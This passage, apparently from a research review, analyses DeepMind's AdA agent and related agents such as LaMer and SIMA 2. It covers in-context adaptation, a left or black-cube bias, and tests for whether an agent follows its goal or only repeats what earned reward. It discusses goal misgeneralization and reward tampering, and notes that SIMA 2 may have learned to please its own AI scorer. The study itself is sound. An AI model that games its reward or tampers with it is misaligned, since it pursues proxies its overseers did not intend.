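A further experiment supports the idea that the agent also learns from its mistakes. Jiang and colleagues trained versions that remembered only their moves, only their written reflections, or both. Within three attempts, these versions solved 34.8%, 56.4% and 55.9% of Sokoban puzzles, respectively. The reflections clearly helped, and adding a record of the moves gave no further benefit.

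LaMer kept its advantage on harder puzzles. It beat the comparison model by 10 percentage points in Sokoban with the most boxes and by 5 in MineSweeper with the most mines. The researchers also trained on four of the six kinds of chore in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and tested on the other two. LaMer succeeded on 81.0% of the tasks that involved cooling an object, compared with 58.1% for the other model, and on 50.2% of the tasks that involved placing two objects, compared with 36.0%.

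Two papers from 2026 continue this work. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* reports substantial improvements that carry over to varied unseen tasks. *MAGE* extends the approach to multi-agent games and rewards the model only for its final attempt, so early failures don't directly reduce its reward, whereas AdA's training counted the reward from every trial.

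### SIMA 2 and practice in generated worlds

DeepMind later took a different approach to agents in 3D worlds. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes an agent built on Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. The agent watches the screen and uses a virtual keyboard and mouse. It learned mostly from recordings of people playing commercial games, followed by reinforcement learning on tasks whose completion could be checked automatically.

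SIMA 2 accepts instructions as sentences, sketches or emojis. When told to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it went to the red one. Ordinary Gemini models completed only 3.2% to 7.0% of the tasks in the training games, so SIMA 2's ability to act must have come from its extra training.

The team tested SIMA 2 on tasks in two games it had not trained on, Minecraft and the Viking survival game ASKA. It beat its predecessor, SIMA 1, by more than 10 percentage points in each game and completed tasks in 26 of the 50 Minecraft categories. On a smaller selection of tasks, people new to the games succeeded in about 32% of those in ASKA and 19% of those in Minecraft.

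The team counted only people's first attempts in these scores because a person learns how a new game works within two or three tasks and is then no longer a beginner. DeepMind measured this kind of rapid improvement in AdA, but the SIMA 2 comparison leaves it out. SIMA 2 also has a short memory because it has to respond quickly.

SIMA 2 can improve at a new game by training on its own attempts. One Gemini model proposes tasks, and another watches video of SIMA 2 attempting them and scores each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as a success. The team then trains SIMA 2 on the scored attempts and repeats the process. In the game ASKA, SIMA 2 at first succeeded on less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, and eventually succeeded on all of them. Its average score passed that of people with several hours' experience of the game.

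The same Gemini model supplied the training scores and measured the improvement, so SIMA 2 could have gained partly by learning what that model scored highly. In a second, more independent check, the agent practiced on tasks that Gemini chose, and researchers then gave it instructions by hand. It progressed much further through the game than before, building a shelter within an hour.

The team repeated the method in worlds created by Genie 3, a model that generates an interactive scene from a description. SIMA 2 practised in urban scenes, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop, and its scores rose on nearly all of them, often by 25 points or more. Its scores also rose on most tasks in natural scenes, such as walking to a red mushroom, although it had not practised in those scenes. Most of the tasks in both settings tested navigation, which is a much narrower skill than working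 out hidden production rules.

In October 2026, Hadsell, Rivas and Qi announced Genie 3's successor in *Genie 4*. Its scenes stay consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as before, according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model*. Google's *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API* lists training AI agents among its uses. Two minutes is long enough for any single AdA trial, but a generated world would also have to apply the same hidden rule in every trial to support tasks like AdA's. DeepMind does not appear to have announced a successor to SIMA 2.

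### How these agents differ from AdA

| Agent | How it gets its goal | Do its weights change as it adapts? | Attempts | What counts as a new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdA | Six-number code | No | 1 to 13 in the main tests | New combination of goal and rules, in new terrain |
| XLand-MiniGrid baseline | Has to infer it from reward | No | 25 | New task from the generator, in one test with an unseen type of goal |
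| Algorithm Distillation on XLand-100B | Has to infer it from reward | No | Up to 500 | New task from the generator |
| LaMer | Text | No | Up to 3 | New or harder puzzle, or an unseen kind of chore |
| SIMA 2, first attempt | Language or images | No | 1 | Unseen game or generated world |
| SIMA 2, after practice | Language or images | Yes | Many, over several rounds of training | Unseen game, or a different type of scene |

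LaMer adapts most like AdA, while SIMA 2 acts in the kind of world most like AdA's. SIMA 2's improvement through practice counts as further training, not in-context adaptation, under the definition used for AdA.

A new task also means something different for an agent built on a pretrained model. AdA started with random weights, so everything it knew about its tasks came from XLand. Qwen3-4B had learned from a large amount of text before LaMer's training began, and it probably knew the rules of MineSweeper. Gemini knew a good deal about Minecraft, and the SIMA Team treated that knowledge as part of the test. They chose ASKA partly because it came out only in 2024, so Gemini was less likely to know it.

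Pretraining also lets these agents pursue a much wider range of goals. AdA can receive only a few hundred, each given as a code whose meaning it learned from rewards. SIMA 2 can attempt almost anything a person can describe, but in a generated world no program can check exactly whether it has succeeded. XLand 2.0 can check success exactly on every frame, which makes it a better place to test whether an agent is pursuing the goal it received.

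## Teaching AdA by demonstration, and the bias this exposed

AdA normally learns a task from its own attempts, but DeepMind also tested whether it could learn from an expert's. In the first trial of an episode, the expert controlled AdA's avatar while AdA's memory recorded what happened. AdA then took over for the remaining trials. For all 30 single-player probe tasks, the expert was a copy of AdA fine-tuned on those tasks. For six of them, DeepMind also used a human expert.

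A demonstration changes only AdA's memory, and its effect is lost when the episode ends, whereas the distillation at the start of training changes AdA's weights. DeepMind compares the method to prompting a language model with an example of the desired behaviour.

### What AdA's memory receives

The demonstrations are in first person. AdA receives the same inputs as when it plays, and none of them indicates who is in control, so its memory stores a demonstration in the same form as an unusually good first trial of its own. Imitation was harder for Bhoopchand and colleagues' agent because it saw its partner from the outside and had to reproduce the route from its own position.

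According to the ICML version of *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, AdA never saw expert play during training. But it had a lot of practice building on its own successful trials, which probably explains why it could use demonstrations at all.

AdA starts each trial facing a random direction, so replaying the expert's actions would usually take it somewhere else. Instead, it has to connect what it remembers with the places and objects around it.

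On the median task, AdA scored lower in its second trial than the demonstration did. AdA with a demonstration still scored higher than AdA without one, whatever the number of trials. The demonstration used up one trial, so AdA gained more from one trial under an expert's control than from one trial of its own exploration.

### Which demonstrations helped

The benefit varied a great deal between tasks. These are some of the results with the fine-tuned expert:

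| Probe task | What the expert demonstrated | What AdA did afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hold Up High | A short route to a pyramid on a plateau | Benefited from the demonstration |
| Find the Cube | A long, winding route | Did not improve |
| Match Colours | One production rule | Triggered the right rule at once, with a perfect score |
| Destroy to Protect | Destroying a black sphere before making the yellow cube | Did not appear to remember the destruction |
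| Three Steps | Three rules | Remembered some of the rules, then explored |
| Irreversible Production | Three rules | Played optimally |
| Small Workstation | Five rules | Remembered some of the rules, then explored |

Demonstrations generally helped with short routes and with solutions that used one or two rules. With three or more rules, AdA tended to score about the same as it did without a demonstration. A demonstration lowered its performance on only one of the 30 tasks.

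DeepMind suggests that the demonstration in Find the Cube was too long for AdA's memory. AdA has direct access to only the last 40 seconds, so a 10-second demonstration stays available until the end of the fourth trial, but a 40-second one starts to drop out as soon as AdA takes over. If AdA keeps up with the expert's pace, it can still access the part of the route it has yet to cover. If it falls behind, it has to rely on the summaries passed between layers, which seemed harder to use in the memory experiments.

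The number of rules may matter partly because longer solutions give AdA more chances to make a mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that AdA remembers every step but carries out each one correctly only 80% of the time. It would complete a one-rule solution 80% of the time, a three-rule solution 51% of the time and a five-rule solution 33% of the time.

One mistake can also make the rest of a demonstration useless. In Small Workstation, the expert moved between the objects without disturbing them, but AdA knocked some out of place, leaving an arrangement that the demonstration had not covered. In Irreversible Production, the objects for the last rule were close together, which DeepMind thinks made the demonstration easier to learn from. To separate errors of memory from errors of execution, researchers could keep a task's rules the same and vary only the distances between the objects.

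AdA also missed some of the subtler parts of a solution. The goal in Antimatter is to keep black and yellow spheres out of each other's sight, by destroying them in pairs or putting something between them. After a demonstration, AdA destroyed pairs, but DeepMind did not see it immediately hide spheres from each other.

### Demonstrations by people

Human demonstrations are a stronger test than demonstrations by a fine-tuned copy of AdA, because the copy moves in much the same way as AdA. DeepMind chose the six tasks for human demonstration to include some where the copy's demonstrations had worked well, some where they had not, and some that the copy could not solve. The share of successes among the six therefore doesn't show how often human demonstrations work in general.

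AdA came close to the best possible performance on two tasks, Hold Up High and Object Permanence: Yellow Cube, and scored higher on both than the person who had demonstrated the solution. It had evidently learned where to go without copying the person's pace.

AdA still failed on a version of Find the Cube in which the cube is visible at the start but not along the route. It also failed on Spacer Tool and Transform to Transport, in which the player can't safely lift or touch the objects it has to bring together. The fine-tuned expert had failed on these last two tasks as well, so only the human demonstrations contained a solution. DeepMind concludes that a successful human demonstration did not give AdA any new ability, perhaps because these tasks were too unlike its training.

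A demonstration can therefore help AdA choose among things it can already do. Yellow Cube is the clearest example, because AdA could reach the cube but usually went the other way.

### The yellow cube and the black cube

Object permanence is the understanding that things continue to exist when they are out of sight. DeepMind made two probe tasks about this, both in the same world and without production rules. In Yellow Cube, AdA can see the goal object, a yellow cube, from the starting point. After AdA has moved a little way, the cube is out of view and AdA has to choose between two paths, with the cube on the right. In Object Permanence: Black Cube, AdA has to find a black cube on the left.

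Although AdA receives the correct goal code in each task, without a demonstration it scored lower on Yellow Cube than on Black Cube when it had only a few trials. The website for *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* reports that AdA tended to explore only the left path for several trials, earning no reward. After one human demonstration, it reliably went to the yellow cube in the second trial. Demonstrations by the fine-tuned expert also raised its score considerably.

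There are only two paths, so a player that goes left and earns nothing should go right next time, but AdA often didn't. This resembles the player described earlier that remembers successes but doesn't rule out failures, although a strong enough bias could produce the same behavior in an agent that usually learns from failure.

The preprint of *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* offers two explanations: during training, AdA may have acquired a preference for black cubes or a tendency to go towards objects on its left. DeepMind's caption to a picture of AdA's paths refers to a bias towards the black cube, while its website refers to the left path.

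The two tasks can't show whether the bias is toward black cubes or toward the left, because the black cube is on the left in both. An agent that always seeks black cubes and an agent that always goes left would both succeed in Black Cube and fail in Yellow Cube. Running the tasks more often would measure the bias more precisely but wouldn't distinguish between these two explanations.

The successful demonstrations don't help either. AdA could have learned from them that the yellow cube brings reward or that the right-hand path does. In both cases it would go to the same place, because the cubes return to their original positions after each trial.

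### Two missing layouts

To separate the explanations, DeepMind could have exchanged the cubes, leaving everything else in the world unchanged, and run the new arrangement once with each goal. The table shows which way three simple agents would go:

| Cube on the left | Cube on the right | Goal | Follows the goal code | Prefers black cubes | Prefers the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Yellow | Black | Left | Left | Left |
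| Black | Yellow | Yellow | Right | Left | Left |
| Yellow | Black | Yellow | Left | Right | Left |
| Yellow | Black | Black | Right | Right | Left |

The first two rows are DeepMind's tasks and the last two are the missing layouts. With the cubes swapped, an agent that prefers black cubes would still fail when the goal was yellow, but an agent that prefers the left would now succeed with the yellow goal and fail with the black one.

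AdA could also have both biases. They would favor the same choice in DeepMind's world and opposite choices after the exchange, so AdA would choose less consistently.

Yellow Cube, unlike Black Cube, is what Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a distinguishing task for either bias. But a task that exposes two biases may not show which of them an agent has.

The best measure would be which path AdA takes first, because its reward also depends on how fast it moves. Over 50 runs, an agent choosing at random would go left half the time on average, with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, so a strong bias would be obvious.

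Langosco and colleagues used a similar approach in one of their maze experiments. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, not counting mazes in which the red line blocked the way. The gem and the line were placed at random, so a preference for one side of the maze could not explain the result.

If AdA preferred the left, researchers would still need to check whether it was responding to the direction or to something about that path, such as its width or slope. They could test this by mirroring the whole world. AdA would keep going left if it was responding to the direction, and would switch to the right if it preferred the path itself.

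### Bias or poor memory

AdA may also have forgotten where the yellow cube was, or never seen it, since it can start a trial facing the wrong way. An agent that guessed would choose each path about equally often, so poor memory alone doesn't explain why AdA consistently moved left. But poor memory could leave AdA to fall back on a bias it would otherwise overcome.

A version in which the yellow cube stayed visible at the fork would test this. *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Voudouris, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used controls of this kind in another 3D environment. In one task, a reward fell behind one of three walls, and in the control version the walls were transparent or absent. A simple program that approached visible rewards but had no memory of hidden ones passed 42% of the controls and 11% of the real tests. Neither of the two kinds of trained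 agent showed robust object permanence, though children aged four to seven did well.

For the same reason, AdA's better score on Black Cube is weak evidence of object permanence. Either bias would lead AdA to the black cube even if it remembered nothing.

Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, developed a statistical way to separate such causes. They analysed 68 agents on 69 tasks in which the agent had to reach a reward. Their model estimated each agent's skill at navigation and vision, together with a left–right bias:

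effect of bias = agent's bias × position of reward

Left is negative and right is positive, so a leftward bias helps when the reward is on the left and hurts when it is on the right. The method needs tasks that vary one feature independently of the others. The goal's colour and position change together between DeepMind's two tasks, so no statistical model could separate their effects from those tasks alone.

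### Would another AdA have the same bias?

A clear result from one training run might not hold for another. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) repeated Langosco and colleagues' yellow-line experiment in a simpler maze and trained more than 1,000 agents across their experiments. When they offered 100 of these agents a green line or a yellow gem, many preferred the line and others preferred the gem. The agents' training differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the training mazes.

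They traced much of the difference to the way images encode colour. Yellow appears in both the red and the green channels, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either one. An agent that relies on the green channel will also go to a green line, which can look like a preference for the shape. Similarly, AdA's apparent preference for black cubes could be a response to something simpler, such as a dark patch in the image.

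Ramanauskas and Şimşek also measured how often an agent reached an object by accident. On its way to a yellow line, one agent stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time, so they treated 80% as a full preference. A test of AdA would need a similar baseline if one cube could lie in the agent's path to the other.

DeepMind trained a smaller version of AdA five times, but it compared the five agents' overall scores, not the paths they chose. Agents with similar scores could still have opposite biases, one to the left and the other to the right.

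## Which goals AdA was pursuing

In the yellow-cube task, AdA received the correct goal code and still took the wrong path for several trials. It is also unclear which goal AdA was pursuing in the tasks it solved, because an agent can score well without aiming at what its designers intended. Shah and colleagues define goals by behaviour, so identifying AdA's goal means finding the description that best predicts what it does, especially in situations that never came up in training.

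Three descriptions are worth separating:

- A code follower tries to bring about whatever the goal code describes. It uses reward only to learn how the world works.
- A reward repeater tries to do again whatever has earned reward in the current episode. It uses the goal code, if at all, as a hint about where to find the first reward.
- A habit-driven agent does what usually paid in training, such as picking up objects and bringing them together, even when the task calls for something else.

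AdA could also be a mixture. It might act on habit until the first reward arrives, for example, and then repeat what earned it.

### Why the reported results can't decide

A code follower and a reward repeater could take identical paths and get identical scores. Suppose the goal is to hold a purple pyramid, and a hidden rule makes one when a yellow cube touches a black sphere. Both agents try combinations until a purple pyramid appears, then pick it up. The code follower does this because the code describes holding a purple pyramid, while the reward repeater does it because the code hints that this might bring reward. In the next trial, both go straight to the cube and the sphere, the reward repeater because picking up the pyramid was rewarded.

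In every XLand 2.0 task, the goal stays the same for the whole episode, so anything that earned reward in an earlier trial must have satisfied the goal's code. DeepMind kept this link between reward and the goal in every experiment in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, including the two-player games and the demonstrations.

Habit can't fully explain AdA's behavior. An agent that had fixed habits and didn't use its memory would average the same score in every trial, but AdA's scores improved across trials on more than 80% of the test tasks.

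AdA's first-trial scores are some evidence that it uses the code. Before any reward arrives, an agent that ignored the code would have to find one goal out of hundreds by chance, yet AdA scored above 0.8 on 40% of the test tasks with only one trial. But some goals are easy to satisfy by accident. Visible production rules can also reveal the goal, because the generator builds the main chain to end in the goal's objects, while dead ends produce only distractors. DeepMind doesn't break down the first-trial scores by goal or by which rules were hidden. Even if AdA relies on the code, it could be using it only as a hint about reward, as a reward repeater would.

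The distinction between a reward repeater and a code follower would matter if an agent found a way to get reward without achieving its goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* treats reward tampering, in which an agent interferes with the process that produces its reward, as a kind of goal misgeneralization. A reward repeater that tampered once by accident would do it again, while a code follower would have no reason to. XLand gives players no way to tamper, so AdA's good behaviour there doesn't help show which kind of agent it is.

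### Tests that would separate them

Researchers with access to AdA could break the link between code and reward in several ways:

| Change to the episode | Code follower | Reward repeater | Habit-driven agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| After three normal trials, the code names a different object, but reward still comes from the old one | Goes to the new object | Goes back to the old object | Does whatever it did before |
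| AdA's reward input is always zero | Satisfies the code in every trial | Follows the code at first, then tries other things | Does whatever it did before |
| The goal code is blank, but reward works normally | Has no target | Finds reward by trial and error, then repeats what worked | Does whatever it did before |

In the test without reward, the later trials can distinguish a reward repeater from a code follower. Both will follow the code in the first trial if the reward repeater treats it as a hint. After satisfying the code several times without reward, the reward repeater has good reason to try something else.

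Researchers running these tests would have to change all three inputs that carry AdA's last reward, two of which are duplicates kept for compatibility with an older format. AdA also never trained on an episode in which the goal changed halfway through, so it might fail the first test only because it can't handle a change. Researchers could check this with a control episode in which the code and the reward both switch to the new object. If AdA adjusts in the control but goes back to the old object when only the code changes, it is behaving like a reward repeater.

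### Familiar goals under new rules

DeepMind excluded training games from the test set but did not exclude training goals, and every test goal was almost certainly also in the training pool. Even a goal ten times rarer than average would be expected to appear in about 100 of the large pool's games, and the chance of it appearing in none would be around 1 in 10⁴². DeepMind used prioritised level replay (PLR) to select the tasks AdA trained on, so AdA may have had little practice with some goals, but DeepMind doesn't report how often it trained on each one.

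The 1,000 test tasks measure how well AdA reaches familiar goals under unfamiliar rules and terrain. This is a demanding test of adaptation, but it doesn't show whether AdA has learned what the parts of the goal code mean or only what to do for each of several hundred codes.

To find out, researchers could train a new agent with some goals left out. The easiest test would omit single combinations, such as "the purple cube is near the yellow sphere", while keeping other goals about purple cubes, yellow spheres and being near. If the agent succeeded at the missing combination on its first attempt, it must have put the meaning together from familiar parts. A harder test would omit every goal about purple pyramids but keep the pyramids in the game as ingredients, so the agent would know the objects but would never have had a goal about them.

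The hardest test is the one suggested earlier, which omits a whole relation, such as "see". The agent could then tell from the code which objects mattered but not what to do with them.

### Tasks in which the usual behaviour fails

Probe tasks reveal AdA's habits better than the test tasks do, because the designers built some probe tasks to penalise behaviour that normally works.

In Push, Don't Lift, lifting an object destroys it, so the player has to push the cubes. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* notes that the vast majority of training and evaluation tasks require lifting, so any sensible player would lift a cube in its first trial. Its behavior after losing the cubes is more informative. A code follower that has noticed the cause should look for another way to move the cubes. A reward repeater has no success to repeat, so it should keep varying its approach.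 A habit-driven agent would keep lifting the cubes.

A second version of the task adds many distractors. The designers expected this to make exploration much harder for a player that ignores the objects named in the goal. Comparing AdA's scores on the two versions would give some idea of how much the goal code guides its search, although the clutter also makes pushing harder. DeepMind charts the reward on both tasks but doesn't discuss the difference.

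Don't Act is the purest test of habit. The player earns reward as long as it leaves two objects alone, and it can't earn reward any faster, so it has nothing to gain from exploring. A code follower would leave the objects alone because the goal already holds, and a reward repeater would do the same because it is already being rewarded. The task takes almost no skill, although AdA chooses its actions partly at random and might sometimes bump into an object. If AdA kept picking the objects up in later trials, the most likely reason would be habit.

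Don't Peek also starts with the goal satisfied, but the player destroys any object it looks at, so the best strategy is to look only at the sky. AdA starts each trial facing a random direction and may destroy an object before it can turn away. To do better next time, it has to learn that looking destroys objects and then stop looking around, which deprives it of its main source of information. Failure is harder to interpret here because an agent that still looks around in its fifth trial may be acting on habit or may not have worked out the rule.

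PLR may have given AdA little practice at leaving things alone. Once AdA had learned to keep still in a task like Don't Act, it would predict the steady reward with little error, and the task would probably drop out of the archive. If AdA later began to disturb things in such tasks again, its errors would rise, but the program would measure the rise only on tasks it happened to draw from the pool.

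Demonstrations help to distinguish a lack of ability from the pursuit of something else. If AdA succeeds after one, its weights already contained the necessary skill. The table applies this idea to several probe tasks:

| Task | Evidence, or the result to look for | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Spacer Tool | AdA fails even after a human demonstration | Lack of ability |
| Transform to Transport | AdA fails even after a human demonstration | Lack of ability |
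| Find the Cube | A demonstration doesn't help, probably because it is too long to remember | Lack of ability |
| Yellow Cube | AdA reliably succeeds after one demonstration | Pursuit of something else |
| Push, Don't Lift | AdA can push the cubes after a demonstration but otherwise keeps lifting them | Would suggest a habit |
| Don't Act | AdA keeps picking up the objects in later trials | Would suggest a habit |
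| Don't Peek | AdA keeps looking at the objects in later trials | Could be either |

The last three rows describe what to look for, not what AdA did. The website for *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* includes recordings that DeepMind selected because AdA couldn't solve the task or adapted very little. Outside researchers could check them for repeated mistakes of this kind.

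### The yellow cube under each description

A code follower would take the right-hand path, either from memory or after finding nothing on the left. AdA kept going left, so it wasn't behaving like a competent code follower.

AdA could have been following the code but confusing the two colours. The code stays the same from trial to trial, so AdA would then repeat the mistake every time unless it checked the result against its reward.

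The idea that AdA repeats rewarded behavior doesn't explain the early trials, because nothing had produced a reward yet. Habit explains those trials, but not why AdA suddenly switched to the right-hand path after a demonstration. Repeating rewarded behavior does explain the switch, because AdA's memory then held a reward from that path.

The simplest mixture that fits is an agent that acts on habit until something brings a reward, then repeats it. An agent that follows the code when it knows where the goal is, and acts on habit otherwise, fits just as well, because the demonstration both provided a reward and showed AdA where the yellow cube was.

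Changing the goal code after the demonstration would separate these two mixtures. An expert would control the first trial and reach one of the cubes, and the code would then switch to the other cube before AdA took over. The researchers would record which path AdA took first:

| Cube reached in the demonstration | Code afterwards | If AdA goes left | If AdA goes right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow, on the right | Black cube | Following the code, or the old bias | Repeating what paid |
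| Black, on the left | Yellow cube | Repeating what paid, or the old bias | Following the code |

In both cases, going right would be the clearer result, because the known bias can't explain it.

Research on simpler agents suggests where the bias might have come from. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object of a certain shape and colour in a maze. Most agents then trained on a second object. The researchers tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 attempts per pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

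The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score based on some of the pairs, then used the scores to predict which object an agent would choose more often in the remaining pairs. Their predictions were correct about 90% of the time. Shape generally influenced the agents more than colour, and black was the least influential feature. Preferences from the first stage of training also lasted through the second, even for features that the second stage didn't reward.

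DeepMind's two cubes differ only in colour. If AdA also relied more on shape than on colour, it might have treated them as nearly the same and chosen between them by a preference for the left. AdA could also have kept a bias from early training, when it imitated a teacher for its first four billion steps and practised mostly simple tasks. However, the maze agents may be a poor guide to AdA, because they received no goal code and learned one or two goals by changing their weights, while AdA trained on hundreds of goals at once.

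The same method could measure AdA's preferences directly. Researchers could leave the goal code blank and offer AdA each of the 66 pairs of object kinds twice, swapping left and right the second time. These 132 layouts would let them distinguish a preference for certain objects from a preference for one side.

### Whether variety protects against proxy goals

XLand's variety probably kept AdA from learning crude proxy goals. Suppose an agent always went to black cubes. Only about 15% of goals mention a black cube (38 of 258 by the earlier count, before negation). In many of the other tasks, the detour would waste time or trigger a dead end, so training would discourage it. Drawing goals at random works against any fixed preference for an object, so the designers didn't have to anticipate this one.

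But some features of XLand hardly varied. Most tasks required lifting, so an agent could learn to lift in every task and lose little reward. Similarly, an agent that always acted would do well if few tasks started with the goal already satisfied.

The link between code and reward never varied. If the intended goal is to satisfy the code and the proxy is to repeat whatever earned reward, then α, Abdel Sadek and colleagues' term for the share of training tasks that distinguish the two, is exactly zero, and would stay zero even if AdA trained on all 10⁴⁰ tasks.

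Random variation can also leave a bias in place. If an object that AdA has lost sight of is equally likely to be on the left or the right, always trying the left first works as well on average as trying the right first. Training would therefore not remove this preference, but would only make AdA less likely to stay on the left after a failure.

### What the minimax-regret study found

AdA's curriculum might have made up for some of these gaps by selecting the rare tasks in which a proxy fails. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied this idea mathematically and experimentally.

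Ordinary training can settle on a proxy if α is no larger than ε, the margin by which training falls short of the best possible average. Their first theorem also shows that if a proxy-pursuing agent can lose more than C on each distinguishing task, and the share of such tasks rises from α in training to β afterwards, the agent can then lose more than βC on average. With α = 0.01, ε = 0.02, β = 0.9 and C = 0.5, this agent would lose at most 0.01 in training but could lose more than 0.45 afterwards. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible but not how likely it is, because it doesn't account for which goals are easier for a network to learn.

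The second theorem concerns minimax regret, in which an adversary chooses the tasks with the highest regret and the agent tries to minimise it. If the agent can tell which task it is in, a perfect agent has no regret on any task. An agent within ε of this ideal therefore has an average regret of at most ε on any mixture of tasks. In the example, it would lose at most 0.02 after training, whatever β was. Conversely, an agent that stays within ε of the best possible result on every mixture must approximately minimise the maximum regret.

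For the experiments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three grid worlds in which a mouse moves through a maze. In each one, most training levels didn't distinguish the intended goal from a proxy:

| World | Intended goal | Proxy | Ordinary levels | Distinguishing levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | Cheese in the corner | Cheese elsewhere |
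| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests, using one key for each | Collect keys as well | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests |

The researchers varied α from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tried 0 and 1. They compared random sampling with PLR and with ACCEL, a method that also makes small random changes to the levels in its archive. Each agent trained for 200 million steps, or 400 million in Keys and Chests. They then tested each agent on 256 levels from the distinguishing generator.

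PLR and ACCEL each used two measures of regret. The practical measure was the highest reward the agent had ever earned on a level minus its current average reward there. The ideal measure replaced that highest reward with the true maximum, which the researchers calculated for each maze.

With random sampling, the agents learned the wrong goal unless at least about 10% of the levels were distinguishing in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, or about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. The agents that learned the wrong goal were still skilled. They did well on ordinary levels, and on the distinguishing levels they were good at reaching the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use.

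Selecting levels for regret usually worked better, because distinguishing levels became more common in the archive. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method avoided the problem when 1% of the levels were distinguishing, and some avoided it with fewer. ACCEL with the ideal measure did very well in all three worlds whenever there were any distinguishing levels, even 1 in 100,000.

The methods still failed in several situations:

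- Each of the other combinations of method and measure had a threshold below which the agent learned the wrong goal. PLR with the practical measure was the least robust overall.
- In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the practical measure did worse than random sampling. An agent seldom earns a high reward by luck when there are only three chests, so its best result so far can be far below the true maximum. The measure then makes a useful level look as if it has little left to teach.
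- If the pool had no distinguishing levels, PLR couldn't create them. ACCEL succeeded in this case only when its edits could turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, for example by moving the cheese.
- Some agents that did well overall had blind spots, certain positions where they didn't reliably reach the cheese.

Choosing levels for low reward instead of high regret didn't help. An adversary that only minimizes the agent's reward can pick impossible levels, and agents trained this way didn't become competent on any levels.

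### How far the findings apply to AdA

AdA trained with the same version of PLR, and XLand 2.0 calculates reward exactly, as the theory assumes. It is therefore plausible that the curriculum reduced some proxy goals, such as a preference for one kind of object, although there are important differences between AdA's training and the setting the theory describes.

DeepMind ranked tasks by temporal-difference error, which can miss an agent that has the wrong goal but expects a low reward. At first, this score could still pick out a rare task that separates the right goal from the wrong one, because an agent that expects cheese in the corner gets a large error when it finds none. But if the agent learns to expect failure before it learns to look elsewhere, the task may leave the archive too soon. Even the practical measure used in the grid worlds would keep the task if the agent had ever reached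 the cheese.

The guarantee is also weaker when the agent can't observe everything about its task. In Three Spheres Jumbled, if finding the right sphere is worth 1, the agent can't avoid a regret of at least 2/3 on its first attempt. An agent that minimises the maximum regret then has no incentive to bring its regret below 2/3 on any other task. It could pursue a proxy on those tasks and still meet the objective. PLR's use of last-trial errors should reduce this problem for AdA.

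The grid-world agents were also much simpler. They had one goal throughout training and no memory, so the experiments don't show whether selecting for regret affects what an agent learns to do within an episode.

The most serious limitation is that PLR could only replay tasks from its pool, and no task in the pool distinguished following the code from repeating what earned reward. An agent that perfectly repeated what earned reward, using the code as a hint, could have no regret on any XLand task, so even an ideal measure of regret would show nothing to correct.

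DeepMind could have created such tasks by giving AdA false information about its reward. The reward AdA receives as an input doesn't have to be the one that training uses to adjust its weights. In a small share of tasks, the program could show AdA a reward for holding a decoy object while still training it on the true reward for satisfying the code. An agent that pursued the decoy would lose true reward and have high regret, so training would push it towards satisfying the code. However, AdA might also learn to rely less on its reward input, which it needs to discover hidden rules. The false rewards would have to be common enough to affect its goal but rare enough that it could still learn from the real ones.
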